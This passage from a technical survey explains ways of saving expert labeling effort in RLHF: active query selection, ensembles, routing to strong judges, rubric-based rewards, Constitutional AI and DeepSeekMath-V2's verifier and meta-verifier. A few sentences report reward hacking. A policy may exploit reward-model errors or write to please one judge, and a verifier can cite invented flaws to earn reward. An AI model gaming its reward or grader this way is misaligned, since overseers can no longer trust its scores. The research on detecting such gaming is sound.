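Most of their training pairs had no human critique, so they trained an auxiliary model to predict the bonus for those pairs. Its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. They fixed this by retraining it at every step on the reward model's latest critiques of the pairs that had a human critique. This required no new human work, because a human critique of two fixed outputs remains valid however many new critiques the developer compares with it. Human critiques of a policy's own outputs go out of date sooner.

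Li and colleagues used the human critiques in more detail. A large language model turned each one into a list of points that a good critique of that pair should make, and an auxiliary model learned to write such lists for pairs that nobody had critiqued. If the reward model's verdict is right, its critique earns a bonus proportional to

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where *m* is the number of points it makes correctly, *u* the number it leaves out and *e* the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The formula punishes errors more than omissions, which discourages the reward model from guessing at faults.

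They also varied the number of human critiques while keeping the same 60,000 comparisons. Compared with using no critiques, accuracy improved with 3,000 and improved further with 6,000 and 12,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the large model that wrote the lists, since it had nothing to work from when there were no critiques.

For both models they tested, average accuracy was about 3 points higher with all 12,000 critiques than with verdicts alone. A policy trained against the larger model rose from 15.2 to 21.4 percent on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark. When the reward model had learned only from verdicts, the policy reached 19.2 percent. Neither project had people critique a policy's new outputs during training, which Ye and Benton's method requires.

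## Choosing which outputs the expert should judge

A developer can also save expert time by not asking questions whose answers would change nothing, as is the case for many randomly chosen comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* gives an example in which a model must classify a remark about the water in vegetables as positive or negative in sentiment. Two of its sixteen answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." An expert's choice between them reveals almost nothing about what makes a good answer. Choosing between "positive" and "Neutral." takes no longer and shows which reading of the remark the expert accepts.

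*Active learning* uses the model's current uncertainty to choose which examples people label next. Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting outputs for critique this way, but other projects report savings of tenfold or far more.

### Noise and ignorance

When a reward model gives output A a 50 percent chance of beating output B, experts may be evenly split, in which case more data won't improve the prediction. Or the model may have been trained on too few similar outputs to predict which one experts would prefer. Statisticians call uncertainty from a split between experts *aleatoric* and uncertainty from a lack of data *epistemic*, and an expert's verdict can reduce only the epistemic kind.

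An ensemble of reward models can help to tell the two apart. Suppose its four copies all predict a 50 percent chance that the expert prefers A. The variance of their predictions is 0. If they are right, the expert's choice is a coin toss, and asking teaches them little. Now suppose they predict 10, 90, 20 and 80 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but the variance is

$$\frac{(-0.4)^2 + 0.4^2 + (-0.3)^2 + 0.3^2}{4} = 0.125$$

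Here the answer settles something, because it favors two of the copies over the other two. The entropy *H* used earlier for the information in a verdict puts a number on this. The information that the verdict carries about which copy is right is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the four predictions:

$$I = H(0.5) - \frac{H(0.1) + H(0.9) + H(0.2) + H(0.8)}{4} \approx 1 - 0.60 = 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

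The same calculation gives 0 bits for the four copies that all predict 50 percent, and for any mistake that all the copies share.

A developer who only wants to know which of two outputs is better doesn't need to know by how much, so some uncertainty isn't worth reducing, as Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Suppose a reward model estimates that one output beats another by 3 points, give or take 2, and that the outputs in a second pair differ by 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is four times as uncertain, but the same output wins anywhere in its range of 1 to 5 points. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the better output is still unknown. Zhao and Jun's rule is to query the pair with the largest *w* − |*m*|, where *m* is the estimated difference and *w* is its margin of error. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3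 for the second, so the expert should judge the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels in a simple case with *d* unrelated kinds of pair, where the true difference is 1 for all but one kind and a small *ε* for the last. A rule that always queries the pair with the widest margin of error needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² labels, because it keeps querying pairs it can already rank. Their rule needs about *d* + 1/*ε*². With 100 kinds of pair and an *ε* of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

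The proof assumes that the developer wants a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, including near-ties. A policy may gain little from learning which of two almost equal outputs is better, and Zhao and Jun do not establish how much the trained policy improves when the rankings are better.

### A hundred small networks

In March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind used disagreement to choose comparisons for a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, one round of training goes as follows:

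1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, 100 small networks each predict the probability that the expert will prefer one response to the other.
3. The expert compares the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, which makes one comparison per prompt.
4. The reward model and the 100 small networks learn from the 64 verdicts.
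5. The policy trains against the updated reward model, on these prompts and on 64 new ones.

Training 100 complete reward models would take far too much compute. The small networks instead all take as input the internal representation from one shared reward model, and together they add less than 5 percent to its parameters. To keep their predictions from becoming identical, the team pairs each small network with a second one, whose random weights never change, and adds the two outputs. Training compensates for the random part where there are plenty of verdicts to learn from, but on unfamiliar responses the random parts still make the predictions differ.

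Because the networks predict probabilities instead of scores, the variance of their predictions is also low for many pairs with a clear winner. If the networks put one response ahead by margins ranging from 4 to 8 points, the Bradley-Terry formula converts those margins to probabilities between 98.2 and 99.97 percent.

The policy gets much more practice than the expert gives verdicts. Each round uses four ordered pairs of responses for each of 128 prompts, or eight pairs per verdict. For a pair of responses A and B, the strength of the update to A is

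$$s_A = P(A \succ B) - \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where *P* comes from the reward model and *ε* is a small positive number that the team calls an *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the reward model gives A an 80 percent chance. Without the nudge, A gets +0.3 and B gets −0.3. With a nudge of 0.05, to take an invented value, they get +0.35 and −0.25.

Without this small nudge, the policy's win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply, as in earlier attempts at online training. The nudge prevented that collapse. Lowering the learning rate delayed the fall, and the team could also return to an earlier version of the policy, but both led to worse results than the nudge. A likely explanation is that making a bad response less probable doesn't determine which responses become more probable, and some of those may be even worse. The nudge makes the total push on the sampled responses slightly positive,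 which should keep the policy closer to text it already writes.

The team compared this method with offline RLHF, in which the starting policy writes all the responses and the expert finishes comparing them before the team trains the reward model and the policy. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method reached the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The team measured both win rates against the starting policy on 1,000 held-out prompts.

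### How much comes from choosing the queries

The tenfold saving comes from both better questions and more frequent updates. Two intermediate methods help to separate these effects. In periodic RLHF, the latest policy writes the responses, and the developer retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. In online RLHF, both models update after every 64 comparisons, with the nudge, but the expert compares two responses chosen at random from the 16.

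Both did much better than offline training, and choosing the pair with the highest variance improved further on online RLHF. Query choice therefore accounts for only the last part of the tenfold saving. A developer who already collects fresh comparisons and updates often should expect better queries alone to save less than a factor of ten. According to the same paper, earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

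In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced the human judges. It scored the two responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability, and chose the winner at random according to that probability. The 100 networks assume the same formula, so they started with a correct description of the noise. Real experts may not fit that description, because they may get tired or change their standards. The reward model also measured the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors would have appeared to improve.

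Frequent updates also cause delays. At 45 minutes each, 20,000 comparisons take 15,000 expert hours. They form 313 batches, and each batch has to wait for the one before, so even 64 experts working in parallel day and night would need 235 hours, or about ten days.

### The projected thousandfold saving

The team also projects that with a million comparisons its method would match offline training on a billion, a saving of 1,000 times. It arrives at this figure by fitting a curve to the win rates of each method:

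$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, *a* the number at which the curve passes a win rate of 50 percent, and *b* how quickly the win rate then approaches 100 percent. The new method has the values $a_1$ and $b_1$, and offline training has $a_0$ and $b_0$. To find the number *N* of offline comparisons that gives the same win rate as *n* comparisons with the new method, set the two curves equal:

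$$\left(\frac{N}{a_0}\right)^{-b_0} = \left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{-b_1} \;\Rightarrow\; N = a_0\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}$$

Dividing by *n* gives the saving, which is proportional to $n^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$. The projection therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the two exponents. If the saving is 10 at 20,000 comparisons and 1,000 at a million, it grows 100-fold while *n* grows 50-fold. This requires $b_1/b_0 - 1 = \ln 100 / \ln 50 \approx 1.18$, so the ratio is about 2.2.

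Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated saving. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons, an exponent ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at a million, while equal exponents would keep it at tenfold. The estimate also assumes that the offline curve holds out to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the experiment, and that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off earlier, it may not match the new method with any number of comparisons, and the saving would then be undefined.

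The formula also suggests that small budgets benefit little. With the rough figures above, the saving falls to a factor of 1, meaning no saving, at about 2,800 comparisons, although the curve was fitted mainly to larger numbers and may be wrong there.

### Borderline advertisements

Selection can help more when the cases worth judging are rare. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google trained language models to recognize advertisements that break its rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1 percent of advertisements are clickbait, so an expert who reads 400 at random would expect to find fewer than four. The procedure starts with a language model that has only a prompt describing the problem:

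1. The model labels a very large collection of advertisements as clickbait or harmless.
2. An algorithm groups similar advertisements into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a harmless one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the algorithm looks for advertisements that lie closest together but have different labels, and experts judge them. If there are too many, pairs that represent a larger part of the collection come first.
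4. The developers fine-tune the model on some of the expert labels and test it on the rest. They repeat the whole procedure until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

The overlaps supply borderline cases, and drawing on many overlaps keeps the cases varied. By the end, about 40 percent of the selected advertisements broke the rules.

Krause and Chang tested this on an easier and a harder task, with two small versions of Gemini. They compared each result with that of the same model fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. The scores below are Cohen's kappa for agreement with the experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

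| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65 percent, while the smaller one hardly changed. Even so, the smaller one matched its earlier result with far fewer labels. All four stopped improving well short of the experts.

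The experiment reduced the number of labels by much less than the factor of 10,000 in the title. That factor refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang report no agreement scores. The models in the experiment trained on about 450 expert labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, which is 220 to 400 times fewer than the 100,000 crowd labels. The experts also labeled about 250 more advertisements to test the models on the easier task and 150 more for the harder one. At least two experts rated every advertisement, so they made roughly 1,400 judgments for the easier task and 800 for the harder one, or 70 to 125 times fewer than the crowd labels.

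The comparison also changes who did the labeling. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so the experts' more careful labels could account for much of the improvement. To isolate the effect of selection, Krause and Chang would have needed to train a model on expert labels for randomly chosen advertisements. They observe that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' own agreement is above about 0.8. Few groups of experts judging research proposals or stories are likely to agree that well.

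### Calling a stronger judge

Selection can also happen during reinforcement learning, when every output needs a score immediately. In *routing*, a reward model that needs little compute scores most outputs, and a better judge scores the ones where the reward model is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 6,766 human comparisons. The strong judge was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before judging.

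Their reward model takes two outputs at once and predicts the difference in their scores. An extra layer measures how far the pair is from the pairs in the training data and produces an uncertainty, which is close to 1 for familiar pairs and higher for unfamiliar ones. The reward model divides its predicted difference by this uncertainty, which shrinks its predictions for unfamiliar pairs. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the judge decides instead. A predicted difference close to zero doesn't by itself trigger a call to the judge, because the outputs may be equally good, and then a stronger judge wouldn't help.

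Score differences are all the policy needs, because an output's advantage here is its average lead over the others in its group.

The table shows how often the combined system picked the better output on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 pairs. For comparison, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
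|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending 42.5 percent of pairs to the judge achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement in a little over half the time needed to judge every pair. Uncertain pairs take the judge longer, but sending them still produced a higher score than sending random pairs when the total time was about the same. In about 540 seconds, routing scored 90.6 percent with uncertain pairs and 89.1 percent with random ones. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which writing style can mislead the judge, the reward model alone scored 68.0 percent. Sending 44.1 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9 percent when the pairs were uncertain and 77.1 percent when they were random.

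The effect on a trained policy was small. A policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1 percent of comparisons on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark. The win rate rose to 29.8 percent when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3 percent of pairs, and to 28.5 percent when it decided about as many random pairs. With fewer random pairs, the win rate was 26.5 percent, lower than with the reward model alone. Extra verdicts from a better judge should do no harm, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

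Routing also uses a human expert's time inefficiently. The judge decided 21,363 pairs during this training run, which would take an expert about 16,000 hours at 45 minutes each. Each verdict affected only the advantages in one group of outputs, and the reward model was not trained on it. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data, which would let one judgment improve the scores of many later outputs.

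### Where random choice does as well

Other projects have found that selection can be useless or even harmful. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained using online direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model of its own. The selection rule first picked the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs in which training had shifted the policy most strongly toward one response over the other. The rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs across several judges and kinds of prompt, and it made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long.

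Selection did make training more stable for the weakest model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs and one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because only some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result is narrower than the title suggests. Their rule measures how varied the policy's responses are, but a policy can write very different responses to a prompt even when a reward model could easily rank them. The Google DeepMind team instead measured uncertainty about the expert's preferences, and found that online training without a reward model performed worse than their method. If selection reduced how much human experts had to read, the extra computing time would also matter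 less, because their reading takes much longer.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured ignorance with an ensemble of small networks, but selecting responses by that measure still produced worse policies than selecting at random. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and a large language model judged them. The researchers used these comparisons to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each improved over its starting model, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

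| How the rule picks two responses | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are probably among the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that seems possible | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
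| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as insignificant. By that standard, picking the most uncertain pair clearly hurt the policy and made no reliable difference to the reward model. Picking pairs with a large gap in predicted quality worked much better. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such comparisons did better than one trained on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for the reward model, which took 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection.

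The last row shows that the policy's improvement had little to do with what the judge knew. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This trained the best policy and the worst reward model. A large difference between the two responses gives DPO a clear direction even if the verdict was obvious, but obvious verdicts waste an expert's time. It might be sensible to let a cheap model label pairs with a large gap and save the expert for pairs that would teach the reward model something new.

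### Labels that change the update

Developers can also select outputs by estimating directly how much a label would change training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where the developer can obtain correct answers for only 20 percent of the mathematics problems. For the rest, the policy's most common answer is treated as correct. When that answer is wrong, training rewards the mistake, the policy makes it more often, and performance eventually collapses.

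Suppose a policy solves a problem eight times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Training without a label would reward the five answers of 12. If 12 is correct, buying the label changes nothing. If the correct answer is 20, all eight attempts are wrong and should have an advantage of zero. If it is 15, training should reward two attempts that it would otherwise have punished. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the advantages with and without the correct label:

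$$g = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

Here $A_i$ is attempt *i*'s advantage under the correct label and $\tilde A_i$ is its advantage under the majority answer, both rescaled as in full GRPO. The distance is 0 if the correct answer is 12, about 2.8 if it is 20 and about 5.3 if it is 15. A label is thus most valuable when some of the policy's attempts reach the correct answer but a wrong answer is more common.

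The developer can't calculate this distance without the label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers on the labels it has bought so far. The first estimates whether the majority answer to a problem is right, and CARE keeps the problem for training if it probably is. For the other problems, the second classifier predicts the distance. CARE buys labels for those with the largest predicted distances and drops the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

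| Which problems have correct labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling a randomly chosen fifth of the problems barely helped, because wrong majority answers to the rest still ruined the training. Choosing the problems with the most varied answers helped little or not at all. CARE recovered 95 percent of the performance gap for the largest model, measured from the untrained model's 25.4 percent.

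But CARE also did better than a rule that was given the true distances, which no real method would have. That rule used the majority answer as the training label for every unlabeled problem, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. Much of CARE's advantage must therefore come from discarding bad training data. Choosing which problems to label still mattered, since results got worse when Wang and colleagues replaced the second classifier with random choice. The method relies on short answers that a program can count, so it would need a different way to estimate mistakes in stories or research plans.

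### When selection is worth trying

Selection seems to work when the rule suits how the labels will be used, and none of the three rules discussed here is a safe default for every use. Selecting outputs on which reward models disagreed helped the Google DeepMind team because each verdict helped train a reward model that then scored many new responses. The same kind of rule hurt results when Melikidze and colleagues trained a policy directly on the selected pairs. In mathematics, the useful labels were those that corrected the policy's own mistakes.

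Selection rules based on a reward model's ignorance also need a good estimate of that ignorance. *RewardUQ* found no estimation method that was best across datasets and model sizes. Small networks attached to a fixed general-purpose model did worse than methods that also adjust the model's inner layers, but they did well when attached to a model already tuned for reward modeling. Larger models tended to be overconfident, which could lead a selection rule to skip pairs they get wrong.

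Developers with only a few hundred judgments can still save some expert time before they have a reliable estimate. From the first judgment onward, they can skip near-duplicates and search for rare cases. The Google DeepMind team identified "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as a pointless comparison before its small networks had learned from any verdicts. Two responses with the same meaning have similar internal representations, so even untrained networks give them similar scores. Google's advertising team likewise found its first borderline cases with a model that had only a prompt.

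## Rubrics and principles applied by model judges

An expert can write a criterion for a question once, and a model judge can then check every answer the policy writes to that question against it. An expert's verdict on two answers applies only to those two, unless a reward model learns to generalize from it. In a run with 500 prompts and 100,000 outputs, the expert would write 500 rubrics, and the judge would use each one to grade 200 outputs.

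Grading with a rubric needs less expert effort when more of the expert's knowledge is written into the rubric. A judge must already know the right dose to apply "gives the right dose", but any model that reads well can apply "recommends about 150 units". *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes it a rule that each criterion should include the knowledge needed to apply it. Its example of a bad criterion is that the answer mentions Canada's capital, which it corrects by adding that the capital is Ottawa.

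### From an answer to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about a 65-kilogram patient who has dangerously acidic blood and needs sodium bicarbonate. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The table applies four criteria adapted from the paper's rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and answer B recommends all 780 at once.

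| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours (essential) | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (important) | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the blood test shows severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Warns about correcting too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | no | yes |

A pitfall is a common or dangerous mistake, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

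$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Answer A gets (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.9 = 0.59 and answer B gets (0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.41.

The ranking is right, but B recommends a dangerous dose and still gets 41 percent of the points. If its group averaged 0.3, B would have a positive advantage and training would make it more likely. Zhang and colleagues used the same weighted average and acknowledge that it isn't the best way to combine criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced the strongest policies overall, perhaps because a judge that considers all the criteria together can mark down a dangerous answer despite its good points.

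### Constitutional AI

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They instead wrote 16 short principles, called the "constitution". One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. It then criticizes and rewrites its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. For example, when the model was asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it first named an app for the purpose. It then criticized that answer as an invasion of privacy and revised it to advise against the idea. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on such revisions, mixed with ordinary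 helpful answers to keep it useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 for each principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the assistant. Crowdworkers rated this assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human harm labels, at the same level of helpfulness.

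The method still required a lot of human work. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers about as well without them.

Using more principles didn't make the revisions noticeably less harmful. Harm may be an unusually easy subject for this method, because a pretrained model has already read a great deal about what people consider harmful and needs only a sentence to point it to that knowledge. A sentence isn't enough when only a few specialists have the relevant knowledge.

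Developers have since moved from general principles to rubrics for individual prompts, which can include facts from a specialist. The judge now often scores the policy's outputs directly during reinforcement learning instead of labeling comparisons for a separate reward model. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes rubrics in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer but a rubric can penalize bad reasoning that leads to a correct one. Developers also train models on documents that explain the principles, or have models reason about the principles before answering.

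### Physicians' criteria and model-written ones

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is probably the largest public example of reusable expert judgment in medicine. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. It contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes, and its criteria cover five aspects of an answer. A subset of 1,000 harder conversations makes models' weaknesses easier to see. The survey notes that models with good average scores were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

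Gunjal and colleagues put the number of criteria at 48,000, or about 10 per conversation and 180 per physician. If each took five minutes to write, writing them all would take 4,000 hours. Human experts would need slightly less time to produce the gradings in Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning budget. But those gradings cover only one policy's stories, while the physicians' criteria can be used to grade any model's answers to the same conversations.

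Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on another 1,000. With 16 answers per conversation, one pass through the training set produces 56,000 answers. Checking every criterion separately would take more than half a million verdicts, which is more than any group of physicians could supply. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that can produce that many.

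| What the training used | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a model-written rubric each added about 8 points to plain judging, and the two together added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model derived from good answers. This suggests that when a good answer is quicker to write than a rubric, an expert can write one good answer and let a model derive the rubric from it.

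For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics written by models instead of physicians. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions, both working from reference answers. In relative terms, the policy scored up to 31 percent higher than with plain judging on HealthBench and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The gain over training with a judge that had a reference answer was small. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final HealthBench grading, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular model scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

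The same experiments suggest where an expert's time would be useful. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not lower the score (38.8 percent, compared with 37.2 for the full rubrics), so careful weighting seems to be wasted effort. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls were poor because anticipating common mistakes takes experience. Writing pitfalls may therefore be where a human expert can add the most.

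Using one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "the response is concise", worked less well than using a rubric for each question, because the generic rubric missed what each question required. The expert's work therefore grows with the number of prompts, but not with the number of outputs.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can be accurate about most answers and still be a poor training signal. With a KL penalty of weight *λ*, the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so it writes mostly outputs with high rewards. Suppose the rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training with *λ* at 0.1, the share of outputs with a reward above 0.9 is

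$$\frac{e^{10} - e^{9}}{e^{10} - 1} \approx 0.63$$

It was 0.10 before training. Less than 1 percent of the new policy's outputs come from the bottom half, so the rubric's ranking of those hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often such a policy would beat the starting one under various kinds of ranking error. Ranking only the top tenth correctly was enough to approach the best possible result at moderate distances from the starting policy. When the top tenth was ranked incorrectly, quality looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

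They therefore wrote rubrics by comparing strong answers:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Strong models write candidate answers, and the current rubric scores them.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring answers, looks for what distinguishes them, and adds or sharpens criteria.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new rubric, using the same pool of candidates.

In one medical case, two strong answers had tied. The new criterion required an answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

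Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The win rates in the table are against a stronger version of the same model.

| Training | General win rate | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on strong answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
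| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Outside finance, the first rubrics did no better than simple imitation. Refining them helped everywhere, provided the answers being compared were strong. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers for the win rates, so the HealthBench column, which uses physicians' criteria, is more independent evidence. The table has no row for a judge without a rubric, so it doesn't show the gain from using one.

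Even the refined rubrics had trouble telling strong answers apart. The rubrics from the last row matched GPT-4.1's preference on 69.8 percent of pairs of weaker answers, but on only 47.9 percent of pairs of stronger answers, compared with 40.3 percent for the first rubrics on the stronger pairs. The figures can fall below 50 percent because a tie counted as a mistake, and two good answers often tie by meeting all the same criteria. An expert writing criteria should probably start from two excellent answers and ask why one is better, instead of listing what any decent answer contains.

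### Training a judge of proofs

With mathematical proofs, the standard is short but applying it takes real skill. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a rubric with three marks: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Existing models applied it badly and often accepted proofs with obvious mistakes. The team, at DeepSeek, therefore trained the judge as well as the policy:

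1. A model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, most of them from competitions, and mathematical experts marked a random sample.
2. A second model, the *verifier*, learned to list a proof's faults and give it a mark. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's, so giving 0.5 to a worthless proof earned 0.5.
3. Experts marked the verifier's lists of faults, and a *meta-verifier* learned from these marks to check whether each fault was real and justified the verifier's mark.
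4. The verifier trained again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
5. The policy trained to write proofs that the verifier marked highly.

Without the meta-verifier, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark but citing a flaw that didn't exist. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's fault lists from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, and the marks stayed as accurate as before.

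The policy also had to grade its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof scored zero, the policy could still earn 0.24 by describing its faults accurately, but it earned nothing if it called the proof perfect.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to help, then automated the marking. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault several times and decides by majority. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

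A hypothetical example shows why both checks are necessary. Suppose a single analysis has a 10 percent chance of finding a subtle mistake. The chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9 percent. But if each analysis also has a 5 percent chance of inventing a fault, 96 percent of perfect proofs would receive at least one false objection. The meta-verifier has to remove these false objections. Checking a specific objection is easier than finding a mistake.

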